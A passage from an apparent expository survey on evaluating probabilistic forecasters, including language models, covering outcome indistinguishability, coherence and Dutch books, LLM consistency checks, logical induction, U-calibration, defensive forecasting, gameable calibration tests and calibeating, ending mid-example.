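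For example, a secret key could determine each outcome through a good encryption method. The outcomes would look like coin flips to anyone without the key. A bettor with the key would know each outcome in advance and earn 0.5 on every contract. If the bettor staked everything each time, its money would double with each case and reach 1,024 times the starting amount after ten. That would be very strong evidence against the forecasts, but only someone with the key could have known which bets to place.

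The forecaster in this example is calibrated and practically unexploitable by any efficient bettor without the key. Its Brier score is 0.25, while a bettor with the key could score 0. Dwork and colleagues acknowledge that their results can be read in two ways. A model can be built to withstand very powerful scrutiny, but it may be wrong in a way that no efficient inspection can detect.

New information, like more computing power, could reveal the pattern, because sometimes the recorded facts don't contain the answer. As Dwork and colleagues point out, a genome identifies nearly everyone uniquely but can't show whether someone will be able to repay a loan. If a bank adds income to its records, a forecaster that passed before may fail new tests that use income. The developer can then continue correcting the old forecasts. The limit on the number of corrections still applies, because each one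 brings the forecasts closer to nature's probabilities. With ε = 0.1, there can be at most 33 corrections in total, however many times the bank adds new information.

### Choosing tests for the errors that matter

If the class contained every possible test, the largest gap would equal the average distance between the forecasts and nature's probabilities, so passing would require nearly perfect forecasts. Less accurate forecasts can pass a smaller class, which is useful when data is limited.

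*Metric Entropy Duality and the Sample Complexity of Outcome Indistinguishability* (Hu, Peale and Reingold, 2022) gives the example of a self-driving car that must recognise obstructions. If large obstructions appear less than 1% of the time, a car with a 1% error rate could miss all of them. Missing some leaves on the road matters much less. A developer without enough data to eliminate all errors can choose tests that focus on large obstructions. A forecaster with a higher average error but a much smaller gap on these tests may well be the better choice.

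Dwork and colleagues show that the number of cases needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of tests, but with the fourth power of 1/ε, where ε is the tolerance, so halving ε multiplies the number of cases by about 16. Hu and colleagues replace the number of tests with a measure of how varied the tests are, so adding many near-copies of a test need not increase the data required. They also prove that this measure determines how much data a developer needs, up to powers of 1/ε and similar factors.

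### Guarantees for many loss functions

The same idea can guarantee good decisions for users with different goals. *Loss Minimization through the Lens of Outcome Indistinguishability* (Gopalan, Hu and colleagues, 2023) starts from the fact that the forecasts are the true probabilities in the simulated world. A user who acts on them there can't do better with any other rule based on the same case records, whatever losses the user cares about. If the user's losses and a rival rule's losses each stay about the same when real outcomes replace simulated ones, the user will also do about as well as the rival rule in reality.

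In the earlier example of insurance at 0.6 against a loss of 1, a user who trusts the AI that always says 0.7 pays 0.60 per question, while a rival who insures only type A questions pays 0.55. In the simulated world, the rival would lose 0.7 on average on type B and pay 0.65 overall, so following the AI looks better there. A test that calculates the rival's cost in both worlds would show the difference of 0.10. If the AI said 0.9 for type A and 0.5 for type B, it would pass this test, and the user would also insure only type A and pay 0.55.

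Gopalan and colleagues turn each pairing of a loss function with a rival rule into a test of this kind. If the forecaster passes all these tests with tolerance ε, every user with one of those loss functions does at most ε worse on average than the best of the rival rules. A forecaster with this guarantee for many loss functions is called an omnipredictor. Earlier work had shown, by a less direct argument, that multicalibrated forecasts provide this guarantee for a broad class of loss functions.

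The new argument also shows that full multicalibration is often unnecessary. Ordinary calibration keeps the user's own losses about the same in both worlds, and multiaccuracy on suitable groups does the same for the rival's losses. If the rival rules choose between only two actions, such as buying insurance or not, then calibration and multiaccuracy together are enough for every bounded loss function. A developer can achieve both by alternately correcting the group averages and recalibrating. Each step lowers the Brier score, and the process takes little more work than multiaccuracy alone.

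The guarantee covers only the rival rules on the list, and those rules can use only the recorded facts.

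## Forecasts that resist exploitation but are miscalibrated

A miscalibrated forecaster always loses money to some bettor, but it can still count as unexploitable if the definition of exploitation excludes that bettor. Some definitions count only guaranteed profits, some subtract trading costs, and some exclude any profit that eventually stops growing. Another standard is whether people who follow the forecasts would have done better without them, rather than whether a bettor can profit.

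### Coherence and sure-loss bets

Suppose a forecaster gives rain a probability of 0.3 and no rain 0.7 every day, in a place where it rains on 60% of days. A bettor who buys a contract each day for 0.3 that pays 1 if it rains earns 0.3 a day on average. But the bettor loses 0.3 on each dry day, so the profit is never certain in advance. The forecasts are coherent, meaning that no set of bets against them guarantees a profit.

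If the forecaster had said 0.3 for rain and 0.6 for no rain, a bettor could have bought both contracts for 0.9 and collected 1 whatever the weather. A set of bets that guarantees the forecaster a loss is called a Dutch book. The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti proved that forecasts allow no Dutch book exactly when some probability distribution fits all of them. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) applies his theorem to language models and notes that a tester can check for Dutch books without knowing which events happened. *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the loss is still guaranteed if the bettor places the bets in separate conversations.

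Because the test ignores outcomes, it can't detect forecasts that fail to match them. Coherence only requires that forecasts fit some probability distribution, so a 30% chance of rain can be coherent however often it rains. *Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar, 2026) gives the extreme example of a perfectly coherent forecaster who is certain that all stock prices will rise by exactly 150%.

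### Consistency checks on language models

Coherence is still useful because testers can measure it today, even for questions about 2028. In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2025) asked language models sets of logically related questions, one at a time, and applied ten checks to the answers. They measured each inconsistency by the largest profit a bettor could guarantee by betting against the answers.

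A bettor could repeat a winning bet forever if prices were fixed, so Paleka and colleagues imagine a market whose prices move as the bettor trades. Moving a price from p to r earns the bettor ln(r/p) if the event happens and ln((1 − r)/(1 − p)) if it doesn't. Suppose a model gives each of two parties a 0.6 chance of winning an election that one of them must win. The bettor's best strategy is to move both prices from 0.6 to 0.5. This earns ln(0.5/0.6) = −0.182 on the party that wins and ln(0.5/0.4) = 0.223 on the party that loses, for a total of 0.041 whichever party wins.

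For a forecast f of any event and a forecast g of its opposite, the guaranteed profit is

−2 ln(√(f(1 − g)) + √((1 − f)g)).

The guaranteed profit is 0 for the rain forecasts of 0.3 and 0.7. It is about 0.01 for forecasts of 0.5 and 0.6, and Paleka and colleagues chose this value as the threshold for failing a check. The sum of 0.89 and 0.01 also differs from 1 by 0.1, but the guaranteed profit for those forecasts is 0.057 because the measure is stricter near 0 and 1.

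Paleka and colleagues then compared these profits with Brier scores. The table shows the correlations for some of the checks, on questions from forecasting websites and questions written from news articles. A positive correlation means the less consistent models also tended to be less accurate.

| Check | Requirement | Website questions | News questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional | P(A) × P(B given A) = P(A and B) | 0.92 | 0.71 |
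| Longer conditional | The same rule for three events | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| And | P(A and B) is possible given P(A) and P(B) | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| Negation | P(A) + P(not A) = 1 | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Paraphrase | Same forecast for a reworded question | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| Or | P(A or B) is possible given P(A) and P(B) | 0.14 | −0.24 |
| All ten checks | | 0.62 | 0.49 |

Only the conditional check reached a correlation of 0.9, and only on the website questions. Each correlation comes from 12 to 14 forecasters, many of them versions of the same model with different prompts, so the negative correlations could easily be due to chance. Part of the pattern also reflects general ability, since the models' error rates on MMLU, the set of exam questions, had correlations of 0.55 and 0.38 with their Brier scores. The conditional check was clearly more strongly correlated with Brier scores than MMLU error rates were.

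One reason may be that the conditional check is harder to pass without knowing anything. A forecaster that assigns 50% to everything passes the negation and paraphrase checks, as Paleka and colleagues note. But it fails the conditional check, because its probabilities for A and for B given A multiply to 0.25, while it assigns 0.5 to "A and B". The guaranteed profit from this inconsistency is 0.069, about seven times the threshold.

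The models in that study are now old, but later work has also found incoherence. Andrews and Sarkar asked 15 models about the next day's return on a stock. They divided the possible returns into four ranges and asked for the probabilities of 14 events, such as the return falling in one range or in either of two. They then used a linear program to find the bets with the largest guaranteed profit for a total stake of one contract. One model gave probabilities of 0.4000 to a small fall, 0.3833 to a small rise and 0.8167 to one or the other. The first two add up to 0.7833, so a bettor could buy a third of a contract on each, sell a third of a contract on the combination and make a guaranteed profit of 0.011.

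The average guaranteed profit ranged from 0.002 for GPT-OSS-120B to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2, a factor of nearly 100, while the Brier scores ranged only from 0.197 to 0.216. The two rankings were similar, with a rank correlation of 0.91, although some of the models may have seen the stock returns in training. Coherence therefore seems to be a fair guide to which models forecast better, at least on this task, but a very poor guide to the size of the differences between them.

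Coherence also depends on how the tester asks. GPT-OSS-120B became significantly less coherent when the prompt mentioned that the user's phone battery was at 70%. When Andrews and Sarkar asked about all 14 events in one query, its incoherence almost disappeared. This effect of asking in a single query may explain why *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) reports excellent results for most models on two simple consistency checks. Both checks compare the possible outcomes of a single event, which a model can easily reconcile if it sees them together.

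### Making forecasts consistent

Even if inconsistent models tend to be inaccurate, removing their inconsistencies may not make them more accurate. Paleka and colleagues tested this on GPT-4o-mini by replacing its forecasts with the prices that the imaginary bettor would set. The corrected forecasts were more consistent on the checks used for the correction, but not reliably on other checks, and they were not reliably more accurate.

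Making the forecasts consistent is likely to improve their accuracy only slightly. Replacing the two election forecasts of 0.6 with 0.5 lowers the sum of their squared errors from 0.52 to 0.50 whichever party wins, an improvement of only 0.01 per forecast. If one party had a 90% chance of winning, the new forecasts would be consistent but each would still be off by 0.4.

*Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026) compared several kinds of correction to forecasts that GPT-5.1 made on ForecastBench questions with a news search. The table shows how each correction changed the Brier score and two kinds of inconsistency, so negative numbers are improvements.

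| Correction | Brier score | Probabilities that should sum to 1 | Probabilities in the wrong order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model trained to reconcile forecasts | −9.3% | −86% | −83% |
| Average of ten runs | −6.6% | −42% | −53% |
| Nearest consistent forecasts | −2.8% | −100% | −100% |
| Language model without that training | +4.0% | −100% | −100% |
| Platt scaling | +1.7% | +28% | +5% |

The two methods that removed every inconsistency did little for accuracy, and one of them made it worse. Platt scaling, the standard recalibration method, made the forecasts less consistent and slightly less accurate. The trained model did best because it also read the reasoning behind each related forecast. Without that reasoning, its improvement in the Brier score fell from 9.3% to 2.7%, so most of the gain seems to come from the evidence GPT-5.1 had gathered for the related questions rather than from consistency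 itself.

### Errors smaller than the cost of trading

Suppose a forecaster assigns a probability of 0.50 to events that happen 52% of the time, and each trade costs 0.03. A buyer at that price loses an average of 0.01 per contract after costs. But an ordinary calibration check on 10,000 unrelated forecasts would easily find the error, since the observed frequency would usually be within one percentage point of 52%.

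If each trade costs 0.03, a bettor's failure to profit can show at most that the forecasts are within 0.03 of the truth on the cases the bettor could pick out. Trading costs can also hide incoherent forecasts, such as probabilities of 0.50 for an event and 0.51 for its opposite. Selling a contract on each at those prices guarantees a gain of 0.01 before costs, but the two trades cost 0.06.

An error of 0.02 would change few decisions when the forecast is 0.50, but it can matter when the forecast is 0.01. Suppose a forecaster gives a 1% chance to floods that happen 3% of the time. Bettors can't exploit this error if they would have to pay 0.04, including transaction costs, for a contract worth 0.03. But suppose a town can pay 1 for protection against a flood that would otherwise cost it 50. Protection is worthwhile if the chance of a flood is above 2%, so a town that trusts the forecast goes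 without it and loses 1.5 on average, 50% more than protection would have cost.

Larger errors can go unexploited when stakes are limited. If a market has room for only 50 one-dollar contracts, an error of 0.10 is worth $5 to a bettor, less than the $8 that FutureSearch's system spent on the question about colds.

These errors are easy to uncover in an audit, because a tester who bets only on paper can set trading costs to zero and stakes as high as necessary. A lack of profitable trades on a real market is much weaker evidence of calibration, particularly for rare events.

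### Logical induction and finite losses

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) developed a version of unexploitability for uncertainty about mathematics, such as whether the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7, which anyone could settle with enough calculation. Coherence is too demanding here because it requires a forecaster to give probability 1 to everything that follows from what it already believes, including theorems nobody has proved yet.

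Garrabrant and colleagues treat the probabilities as prices of shares, each of which pays $1 if a particular statement is true. The forecaster publishes new prices every day, while a slower process proves more theorems. A trader's possible gains and losses on a given day are those it would have in any outcome that the proofs have not yet ruled out. The trader exploits the forecaster if, over all days, its possible losses have a limit but its possible gains do not. The forecaster meets the logical induction criterion if no efficient trader can exploit it. A trader is efficient if the time it needs to choose its trades grows no faster than some fixed power of the number of days.

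For example, a forecaster fails the criterion if it prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents forever. A trader who buys one share a day gains 50 cents on each, so the total profit grows without limit, while the trader risks only the money spent before the statement is proved. Garrabrant and colleagues give an algorithm that meets the criterion, though they describe it as impractical.

Several calibration results follow for statements that someone can eventually prove or disprove. Suppose the forecaster prices infinitely many of these statements at about 80%. The share of them that are true either settles at about 80% or returns to about 80% infinitely often. The same holds, with zero in place of 80%, for the average gap between price and truth on any infinite set of statements that an efficient rule can pick out using past prices. The gap is certain to shrink to zero if a fast program can work out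 whether each statement in the set is true before the forecaster has to price the next one.

Without that condition about feedback, good forecasts can look miscalibrated. Garrabrant and colleagues describe statements in clusters of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on. The statements in a cluster are either all true or all false, depending on a digit of π that nobody can calculate in time, so the right price for each is 50 cents. But if the first 111 statements are false and the next 1,000 are true, then 90% of the statements so far are true. If the next 10,000 are false, the figure drops to 9%. The forecaster looks badly miscalibrated both times, although no efficient trader could have predicted the swings. The same thing can happen to an AI if a thousand of its forecasts depend on one election.

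The criterion also permits errors that a trader could have predicted, as long as there are finitely many. Suppose someone replaces the first million prices of a successful forecaster with nonsense. A trader who buys or sells one share at each of those prices can gain at most $1 million from them. Traders who trade more shares could gain more, but no trader's gain would be unlimited, so the altered forecaster still meets the criterion.

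Those errors could be in the forecasts that matter most. Suppose we apply the same criterion to ordinary events, and a forecaster answers only 20 questions about pandemics, gives each a probability of 0.01, and all 20 pandemics happen. Someone who bought one contract on each would have gained 19.8, which the criterion allows because the gain is finite. A betting test like those used for weather and inflation forecasts would detect the error. A bettor who put 1% of its money into each contract would have nearly doubled its money every time and finished with almost a million times its starting amount.

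The criterion sets no deadline for good forecasts either, and Garrabrant and colleagues acknowledge that convergence may take a very long time. The criterion is a reasonable definition of good reasoning for a system that runs forever, but no finite record could show whether a forecaster meets it.

### U-calibration

People who use forecasts may care more about making good decisions than about whether bettors can exploit the forecaster, and a low Brier score does not guarantee good decisions. *U-Calibration* (Kleinberg, Paes Leme and colleagues, 2023) describes a forecaster who always says 0% or 100% and is right 80% of the time, about events that happen half the time. Its Brier score is 0.20, better than the 0.25 for always saying 50%. But suppose each event would cost an uninsured user 1, and insurance costs 0.1. A user who trusts the constant 50% forecast always insures and pays 0.10 per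 event. A user who trusts the other forecaster insures half the time, loses 1 in a fifth of the remaining cases, and so pays 0.15 per event on average.

Kleinberg and colleagues therefore define U-calibration error as the most that any user with bounded losses could have gained by ignoring the forecasts and relying on the event's overall frequency. They prove that a tester can estimate this error to within a factor of two by checking only users who choose between two actions, such as insuring or not, at every possible threshold.

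A forecaster can have almost no U-calibration error and still be badly miscalibrated. In an example from Kleinberg and colleagues, an event happens every day in the first half of a period and never in the second. The forecaster starts at 100% and then always predicts the share of past days on which the event happened. If the event is rain and the period is 1,000 days, the forecast stays at 100% for the first 500 days, then falls slowly to 80% on day 625, 60% on day 833 and 50% on day 1,000, even though it never rains again. The average forecast in the dry half is 69%, so the expected calibration error over the whole period is about 0.35.

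Suppose rain costs a user 1 a day and insurance costs 0.6 a day. The user insures until day 833, pays about 500 in total and has no losses afterwards. Someone who relied on the overall frequency of 50% would never insure and would lose 500 over the 500 wet days. If insurance costs 0.8, the user stops on day 625 and again pays 500. If it costs less than 0.5, both people insure every day and pay the same. So no user has a reason to prefer the constant 50%.

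But this guarantee is weak. A user who noticed that it never rained after a forecast below 100% could have insured for only the first 500 days and paid 300 instead of 500. Calibration prevents this kind of regret, but U-calibration does not. The forecaster is also easy to exploit, since a bettor who sold one contract on each dry day would have gained 0.69 on average. U-calibration protects users from doing worse than they would by relying on the overall frequency, but it does not protect the forecaster against bettors.

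A forecaster can achieve U-calibration faster than calibration. Kleinberg and colleagues give an algorithm that draws each forecast at random from values near the running average, with less spread as the record grows, so each user changes gradually from one action to the other. Over T forecasts, the expected U-calibration error grows only in proportion to the square root of T, whatever the outcomes are. No method can guarantee total calibration error that grows more slowly than T^0.528, and the best method they cite achieves T^(2/3). For 10,000 forecasts, ignoring constants, the U-calibration error is 100, compared with 129 for the lower limit on calibration error and 464 for the best cited method.

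### Which errors matter

Some calibration errors harm nobody. Kleinberg and colleagues imagine forecasts that all differ but stay within 0.001 of 0.5, slightly above it when the event is going to happen and slightly below when it is not. Each value occurs only once, so strictly comparing each value with its outcome of 0 or 1 gives an error of nearly 0.5. Yet everyone who follows these forecasts does at least as well as with a constant 0.5, and rounding them to two decimal places removes the error. The swings in the clusters of statements about π are similarly harmless, because no better forecasts were available.

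An error is dangerous when it leads someone to make the wrong high-stakes decision. An error smaller than the trading cost is therefore usually harmless for forecasts near 50% but can be serious for forecasts of floods. Finite losses are more worrying because betting tests normally give every contract the same payout, while one wrong forecast about a pandemic can do more damage than a million wrong forecasts about football. A tester can partly correct for this by assigning a separate bettor to the high-stakes questions and checking its winnings after a fixed number of outcomes.

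Coherence offers the least protection, because it doesn't limit how wrong a forecast can be. A forecaster that gives a reactor accident a probability of 0.0001 and its absence 0.9999 is coherent whatever the true risk. Consistency checks are still worth running on questions that won't have answers for years, because a failed check proves that at least one forecast is wrong.

Kleinberg and colleagues suggest that the danger of relying on U-calibrated forecasts depends on whether anyone controls the outcome. They see no obvious need to insist on full calibration for weather forecasts, because the weather does not respond to what people do about them. But a computer hacker might respond to a company's defences. If the company forecasts attacks using the share of past days that had one, the hacker can stay quiet until the forecast falls below the level at which the company pays for protection,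 and then attack.

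## Passing a calibration test without knowing the subject

A forecaster can pass a calibration test on any sequence of outcomes without knowing anything about the events. *Asymptotic Calibration* (Foster and Vohra, 1998) proves this by treating forecasting as a game against Nature, an opponent that picks the outcomes and may try to make the forecaster fail. If the forecaster can choose its forecasts partly at random, it can make its calibration error as small as it likes over a long enough record. Without that randomness, Nature can keep it from being calibrated.

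*Calibration*, a later survey by Foster and Vohra (2011), gives a short proof. Suppose Nature had to reveal its plan first, including the odds of any coin flips. The forecaster could then work out the chance of rain each day and round it to the nearest 10%. Rounding moves a forecast by at most 0.05, so K, the calibration part of the Brier score, would be at most about 0.0025 over a long record. Finer rounding would lower that limit. By the minimax theorem of game theory, a forecaster who can randomize can guarantee the same result without seeing Nature's plan. The proof shows that a suitable strategy exists, but not how to compute it.

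### Leaving the bettor nothing to bet on

*Defensive forecasting* gives an explicit method. It changes the order of the betting game, so that the bettor first announces the stake s(p) it would choose at every possible price p, and the forecaster then picks the price. Suppose the stake varies continuously, meaning that it never jumps as the price changes. The forecaster follows a simple rule:

- If the stake is zero at some price, forecast that price.
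- If the stake is positive at every price, forecast 1.
- If the stake is negative at every price, forecast 0.

One of these three cases always applies, because a continuous stake can't go from positive to negative without passing through zero. The bettor gains s(p)(y − p), which is 0 in the first case. In the second, the bettor pays 1 for a contract that never pays more than 1. In the third, the bettor sells a contract for nothing and may have to pay out 1 on it. The bettor's money therefore never grows, whatever the outcome.

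For example, a bettor who thinks rain has a 60% chance might buy 10 × (0.6 − p) contracts, where p is the forecaster's probability. The forecaster copies the bettor's opinion by saying 0.6, so the bettor buys nothing.

A forecaster can be calibrated about rain without any knowledge of the weather by playing against an imaginary bettor designed to profit from miscalibration. In a simplified version, the bettor's stake at price p is the sum of the forecaster's past errors (outcome minus forecast), with more weight on forecasts that were close to p. If it has rained more often than forecast on days with forecasts near 30%, the bettor would buy at 30%. The forecaster looks for a price at which the nearby errors cancel out by repeatedly halving the range of possible prices. Ten halvings narrow the range to about 0.001.

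*Defensive forecasting* tests this method on 1,000 simulated coin flips, followed by 1,000 zeros and then 1,000 ones. During the coin flips, the method's forecasts were almost the same as the running frequency of ones. They fell fairly quickly once the zeros began. When the ones began, the forecasts rose again but paused around 0.5.

Forecasts can pass a weak calibration test and still be terrible. *In Defense of Defensive Forecasting* (Perdomo and Recht, 2025) derives a method for passing a test that only compares the average forecast with the average outcome. The forecaster gives a 0% chance of rain on the first day, then 100% after each wet day and 0% after each dry one. After 1,000 days, its average forecast is within 0.001 of the share of wet days. But if it rains every other day, starting with the first, every forecast is wrong and the Brier score is 1, the worst possible.

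### Why the forecaster needs to randomize

The defensive rule doesn't work against a bettor whose stake jumps. In the standard counterexample, from the statistician Philip Dawid, an event happens exactly when the forecast is below 0.5. Every forecast is then wrong by at least 0.5, so K is at least 0.25. A bettor who buys one contract at any price below 0.5 and sells one at any other price gains at least 0.5 each time. This bettor's stake jumps from 1 to −1, so no price makes it zero.

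The defensive forecasts would settle very close to 0.5 against this kind of event. They would still be miscalibrated, but only a tester who could tell 0.4999 from 0.5 would notice. Anyone else would see a forecast of 50% every day for an event that happens half the time.

Randomization protects the forecaster even from the sharper tester. Suppose the forecaster picks 0.49 or 0.51 with equal probability, and the outcome can't depend on the pick. The bettor bets on the event at 0.49 and against it at 0.51, so whether or not the event happens, it gains 0.51 half the time and loses 0.49 the other half. The bettor's average profit falls from at least 0.5 to 0.01, and picking between 0.499 and 0.501 would reduce it to 0.001.

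Perdomo and Recht do this more generally by computing a defensive forecast and rounding it at random. On a grid with steps of 0.05, a forecast of 0.89 becomes 0.90 with probability 0.8 and 0.85 with probability 0.2, which keeps the average at 0.89.

The timing of the random pick matters. *Faster online calibration without randomization* (Gupta and Ramdas, 2022) explains that researchers usually assume Nature sees everything the forecaster does except its randomization. A hacker like the one in the earlier example could break this assumption by reading the day's forecast before deciding whether to attack. Attacking only when the forecast is below 50% would make any forecaster miscalibrated.

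### Tests that an ignorant forecaster can pass

Checking calibration on more subsets of days may expose an ignorant forecaster. Suppose the weather repeats a pattern of two dry days and two wet days, and the forecaster always says 50%. The forecaster is calibrated overall, and also on odd and even days separately. But it always rains after two dry days, so a tester who checks those days will find that the forecaster is miscalibrated on them.

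Adding more checks of this kind doesn't solve the problem. Foster and Vohra's survey describes a theorem by Sandroni, Smorodinsky and Vohra, extending earlier work by Ehud Lehrer, which shows that a randomizing forecaster with no knowledge of the weather can eventually be calibrated on every subset of days that a computer program could pick out from past outcomes. The theorem concerns the long run, so a finite record may still reveal errors on some subsets.

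Alvaro Sandroni proved an even more general result in 2003. *The Complexity of Forecast Testing* (Fortnow and Vohra, 2006) presents it as a theorem about any test that reaches a verdict after a finite number of outcomes and is very likely to pass a forecaster who knows the true probabilities, whatever they are. For every such test, some randomized method is just as likely to pass without any knowledge of the events.

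The proof again uses the minimax theorem. If Nature chooses at random between several probability distributions, the result is another probability distribution, and a forecaster who knew it would pass the test. By the theorem, the forecaster can do equally well without knowing it. *Calibration and Expert Testing* (Olszewski, 2015) surveys many results of this type, in which the forecaster needs to know only the test.

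Keeping the test secret isn't enough to prevent this. If the tester chooses at random between several tests that all have Sandroni's two properties, the resulting test has them too, so the theorem still applies.

*Testable forecasts* (Pomatto, 2021) gives an example of how easily a forecaster can game a reasonable-looking test. The forecaster must give a probability to each of the 1,024 possible sequences of ten wet or dry days. It passes if it gives the actual sequence a higher probability than a benchmark does. The benchmark treats each day as a fair coin flip, so it gives every sequence a probability of 1/1,024. An ignorant forecaster can pick one sequence at random, give it a probability of zero, and give each of the others 1/1,023. It then fails only if the sequence it picked occurs, which has a chance of about 0.1%.

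The tester could require the forecaster's probability to be 20 times the benchmark's, as in a betting test. The trick would then fail, but so would a true expert in a place where the weather behaves like a fair coin, because no forecaster can reliably beat the right probabilities.

### Tests that are harder to game

A tester who knows something about the events can better distinguish experts from ignorant forecasters. Suppose the tester knows that rain has the same chance every day, independently of other days, and asks the forecaster to name that chance in advance. The forecaster passes if its number is within 0.02 of the fraction of days with rain over 10,000 days. An expert who knows the chance will almost certainly pass. An ignorant forecaster has to guess, and no method of guessing is likely to pass for every possible chance.

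Pomatto shows when this approach works in general. The tester starts with a set of probability distributions that could be true. A test that can separate experts from ignorant forecasters exists exactly when some weighted average of these distributions is clearly different from every distribution in the set. In the rain example, an even mixture of a 20% climate and an 80% climate is not a climate with one constant chance of rain, because a run of wet days would make further rain more likely. This approach seems promising for well-understood physical processes, but nobody has a theory of wars or elections that narrows the possibilities nearly as much.

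Another way out is to drop the requirement that the test reach a verdict in finite time. Dekel and Feinberg proposed a test in which the forecaster hands over its whole method, including what it would forecast after every possible history. The test links each method to a set of infinite outcome sequences. The method gives this set probability one, but few other methods give it any probability. The original version could be gamed, but Dekel and Feinberg found a modified version that can't be, given an extra assumption about infinite sets. Olszewski and Sandroni (2009), in *A nonmanipulable test*, also constructed a test that an ignorant forecaster can't pass by randomizing.

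These tests are impractical. Even those that can reject a forecaster in finite time may take extremely long to do so. They also require forecasts for histories that never happened, and Foster and Vohra report in their survey that tests without this information can again be gamed under broad conditions. An auditor could get these forecasts by asking an AI model about invented histories, but the tests could still take just as long.

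Limits on computing power offer a more realistic way around Sandroni's theorem, because the ignorant strategy in it may be very slow. Fortnow and Vohra describe a test that treats the outcomes as a large number followed by its possible prime factors. A forecaster fails only if the factors are correct and it gave them a very low probability after seeing the number. Someone who knows the true probabilities rarely fails, since events they consider very unlikely rarely happen. But an ignorant forecaster that always passed would have to factor any such number, and no known method can do this quickly on an ordinary computer.

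This doesn't protect calibration tests. According to *Expressible inspections* (2013), researchers have found a reasonably fast gaming strategy for every calibration test. The factoring test also relies on outcomes with a special mathematical structure, which rain and elections don't have.

Comparing rival forecasters may be the most useful way to stop ignorant ones from passing. Feinberg and Stewart proposed a "cross-calibration" test, which checks each forecaster's calibration separately for every combination of the rivals' forecasts. Suppose one AI forecasts 0.7 on all 1,000 questions in the running example, and a rival forecasts 0.9 on type A and 0.5 on type B. When the forecasts are 0.7 and 0.9, the event happens 90% of the time, so the first AI fails and the rival passes. An ignorant forecaster can't reliably pass this test unless it knows how its rivals will forecast.

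But if none of the forecasters is an expert, comparing them may not reveal that. Foster and Vohra describe a result by Olszewski and Sandroni that even if none of the rivals knows the truth, they can all pass with false forecasts, without coordinating. Close scores between AI systems and superforecasters are therefore good evidence about their relative skill, but they can't show that either group knows the right probabilities.

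### The case for forecasting to the test

Perdomo and Recht argue that correcting past errors is a legitimate and useful way to forecast. Anyone who can say exactly how they will judge forecasts can often derive a method guaranteed to do well by that standard, without assuming anything about the future.

Some of these guarantees are valuable. Suppose a company can see the forecasts of 100 rival systems before it makes its own, and learns each outcome before the next question. Perdomo and Recht give a method whose average Brier score over T questions is at most ln(100)/(2T) worse than the best rival's, whatever the outcomes are. For 1,000 questions, that is 0.0023. The company doesn't need to know in advance which rival is best, or anything about the questions.

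Defensive forecasts can also meet several standards at once. For example, they can be nearly calibrated and have a Brier score close to that of the best simple formula based on the recorded facts. But Perdomo and Recht stress that the forecasts are only as good as the baseline. If all 100 rivals are poor, a forecaster that matches the best of them may be poor too.

The opposing worry is that passing a published test shows only skill at passing that test. Perdomo and Recht's example of a test that is too easy to game supports this. Each day, a forecaster must name a limit that rainfall has a 90% chance of staying below. The forecaster can pass without any rainfall data by naming an absurdly high limit on nine days out of ten and a negative one on the tenth, because rainfall will then stay below the limit exactly 90% of the time.

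Both positions seem right, because people use tests for different purposes. A company that wants a Brier score close to the best of 100 systems gets one, whether or not the method involves any understanding of the questions. But error correction can produce a good calibration record without any understanding of wars, which matters if a ministry uses that record as evidence that an AI understands wars and will therefore be right about the next one.

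### Calibeating a rival

A forecaster could become calibrated by ignoring everything it knows, which would make its forecasts less useful. Foster and Hart developed calibeating to avoid this. A forecaster calibeats a rival if its Brier score is no higher than the rival's refinement score. Its Brier score is then lower than the rival's by at least the rival's calibration error.

A simple way to do this is to look up all the earlier cases in which the rival gave the same forecast, such as 30%, and forecast the share of them in which the event happened. For the earlier forecaster who says 75% before wet days and 25% before dry ones, the method would soon produce forecasts of 100% and 0%.

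Foster and Hart give a limit on how much the method loses while it learns. For a rival that uses only the 11 values 0%, 10% and so on up to 100%, the limit is about 0.06 in Brier score after 1,000 cases and 0.009 after 10,000. The actual loss would often be smaller.

Calibeating can preserve a rival's expertise but can't add any. If the rival says 0.7 on all 1,000 questions, the method will also settle close to 0.7 on all of them, because it has no information that distinguishes type A questions from type B. *Calibeating Made Simple* (2026) describes calibeating as a way to process the output of an external model, such as a machine learning system. A copycat can therefore get a better Brier score than the expert it copies, as long as it sees the expert's forecasts first. To identify the expert, a tester has to know where each forecaster gets its information.

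In 2026 Foster and Hart found that calibeating a rival on the Brier score doesn't guarantee beating it on other proper scoring rules. Their example, the pair of perfectly calibrated forecasters mentioned earlier, covers ten days. The rival gives a 20% chance of rain on five days, one of which is wet, and 80% on the other five, four of which are wet. The calibeater correctly says 100% on two days and 0% on two others, and says 50% on the remaining six, three of which are wet. The calibeater has the better Brier score, 0.15 against 0.16, but the rival does slightly better on another common rule, the spherical score.

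The calibeater has the better Brier score, but it can still be worse than the rival for someone making a decision. Suppose rain costs an uninsured user 1 and insurance costs 0.5 a day. A user who follows the rival pays 2.5 to insure on the five 80% days and loses 1 on the one 20% day when it rains, for a total of 3.5. A user who follows the calibeater pays 1 to insure on the two 100% days. On the six 50% days, insuring and not insuring both cost 3, so the total is 4.

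Foster and Hart's solution is "complete calibeating", which requires calibration for every combination of the two forecasts. The calibeater in the example fails this, because it forecasts 50% on three days when the rival forecasts 20%, and all three are dry. A forecaster can achieve complete calibeating by running a separate randomized calibration method for each of the rival's forecast values. The forecaster's users can then ignore the rival without losing anything, whatever bounded losses they face. But complete calibeating needs more data, since 11 possible forecasts from each side make 121 combinations.

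The simple method of using past averages doesn't give this protection. Suppose dry and wet days alternate, starting with a dry day, and the rival always gives the same forecast. If the simple method starts at 50%, it will forecast 50% before every dry day and less than 50% before every wet one, starting at 0% and rising toward 50%. A user who takes an umbrella whenever the forecast is at least 50% will be wrong every day, while one who always takes an umbrella will be right half the time.

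### When honest forecasts get a worse score

A forecaster can also sometimes improve its calibration score by saying something it knows to be wrong. Suppose rain has a 50% chance on each of 100 days, the forecaster says 50% each day, and it rains on 55 of them. For the next 100 days, the forecaster knows exactly when it will rain. If it honestly says 100% or 0% each day, its expected calibration error over all 200 days is 0.025, because of the five extra wet days in the first 100.

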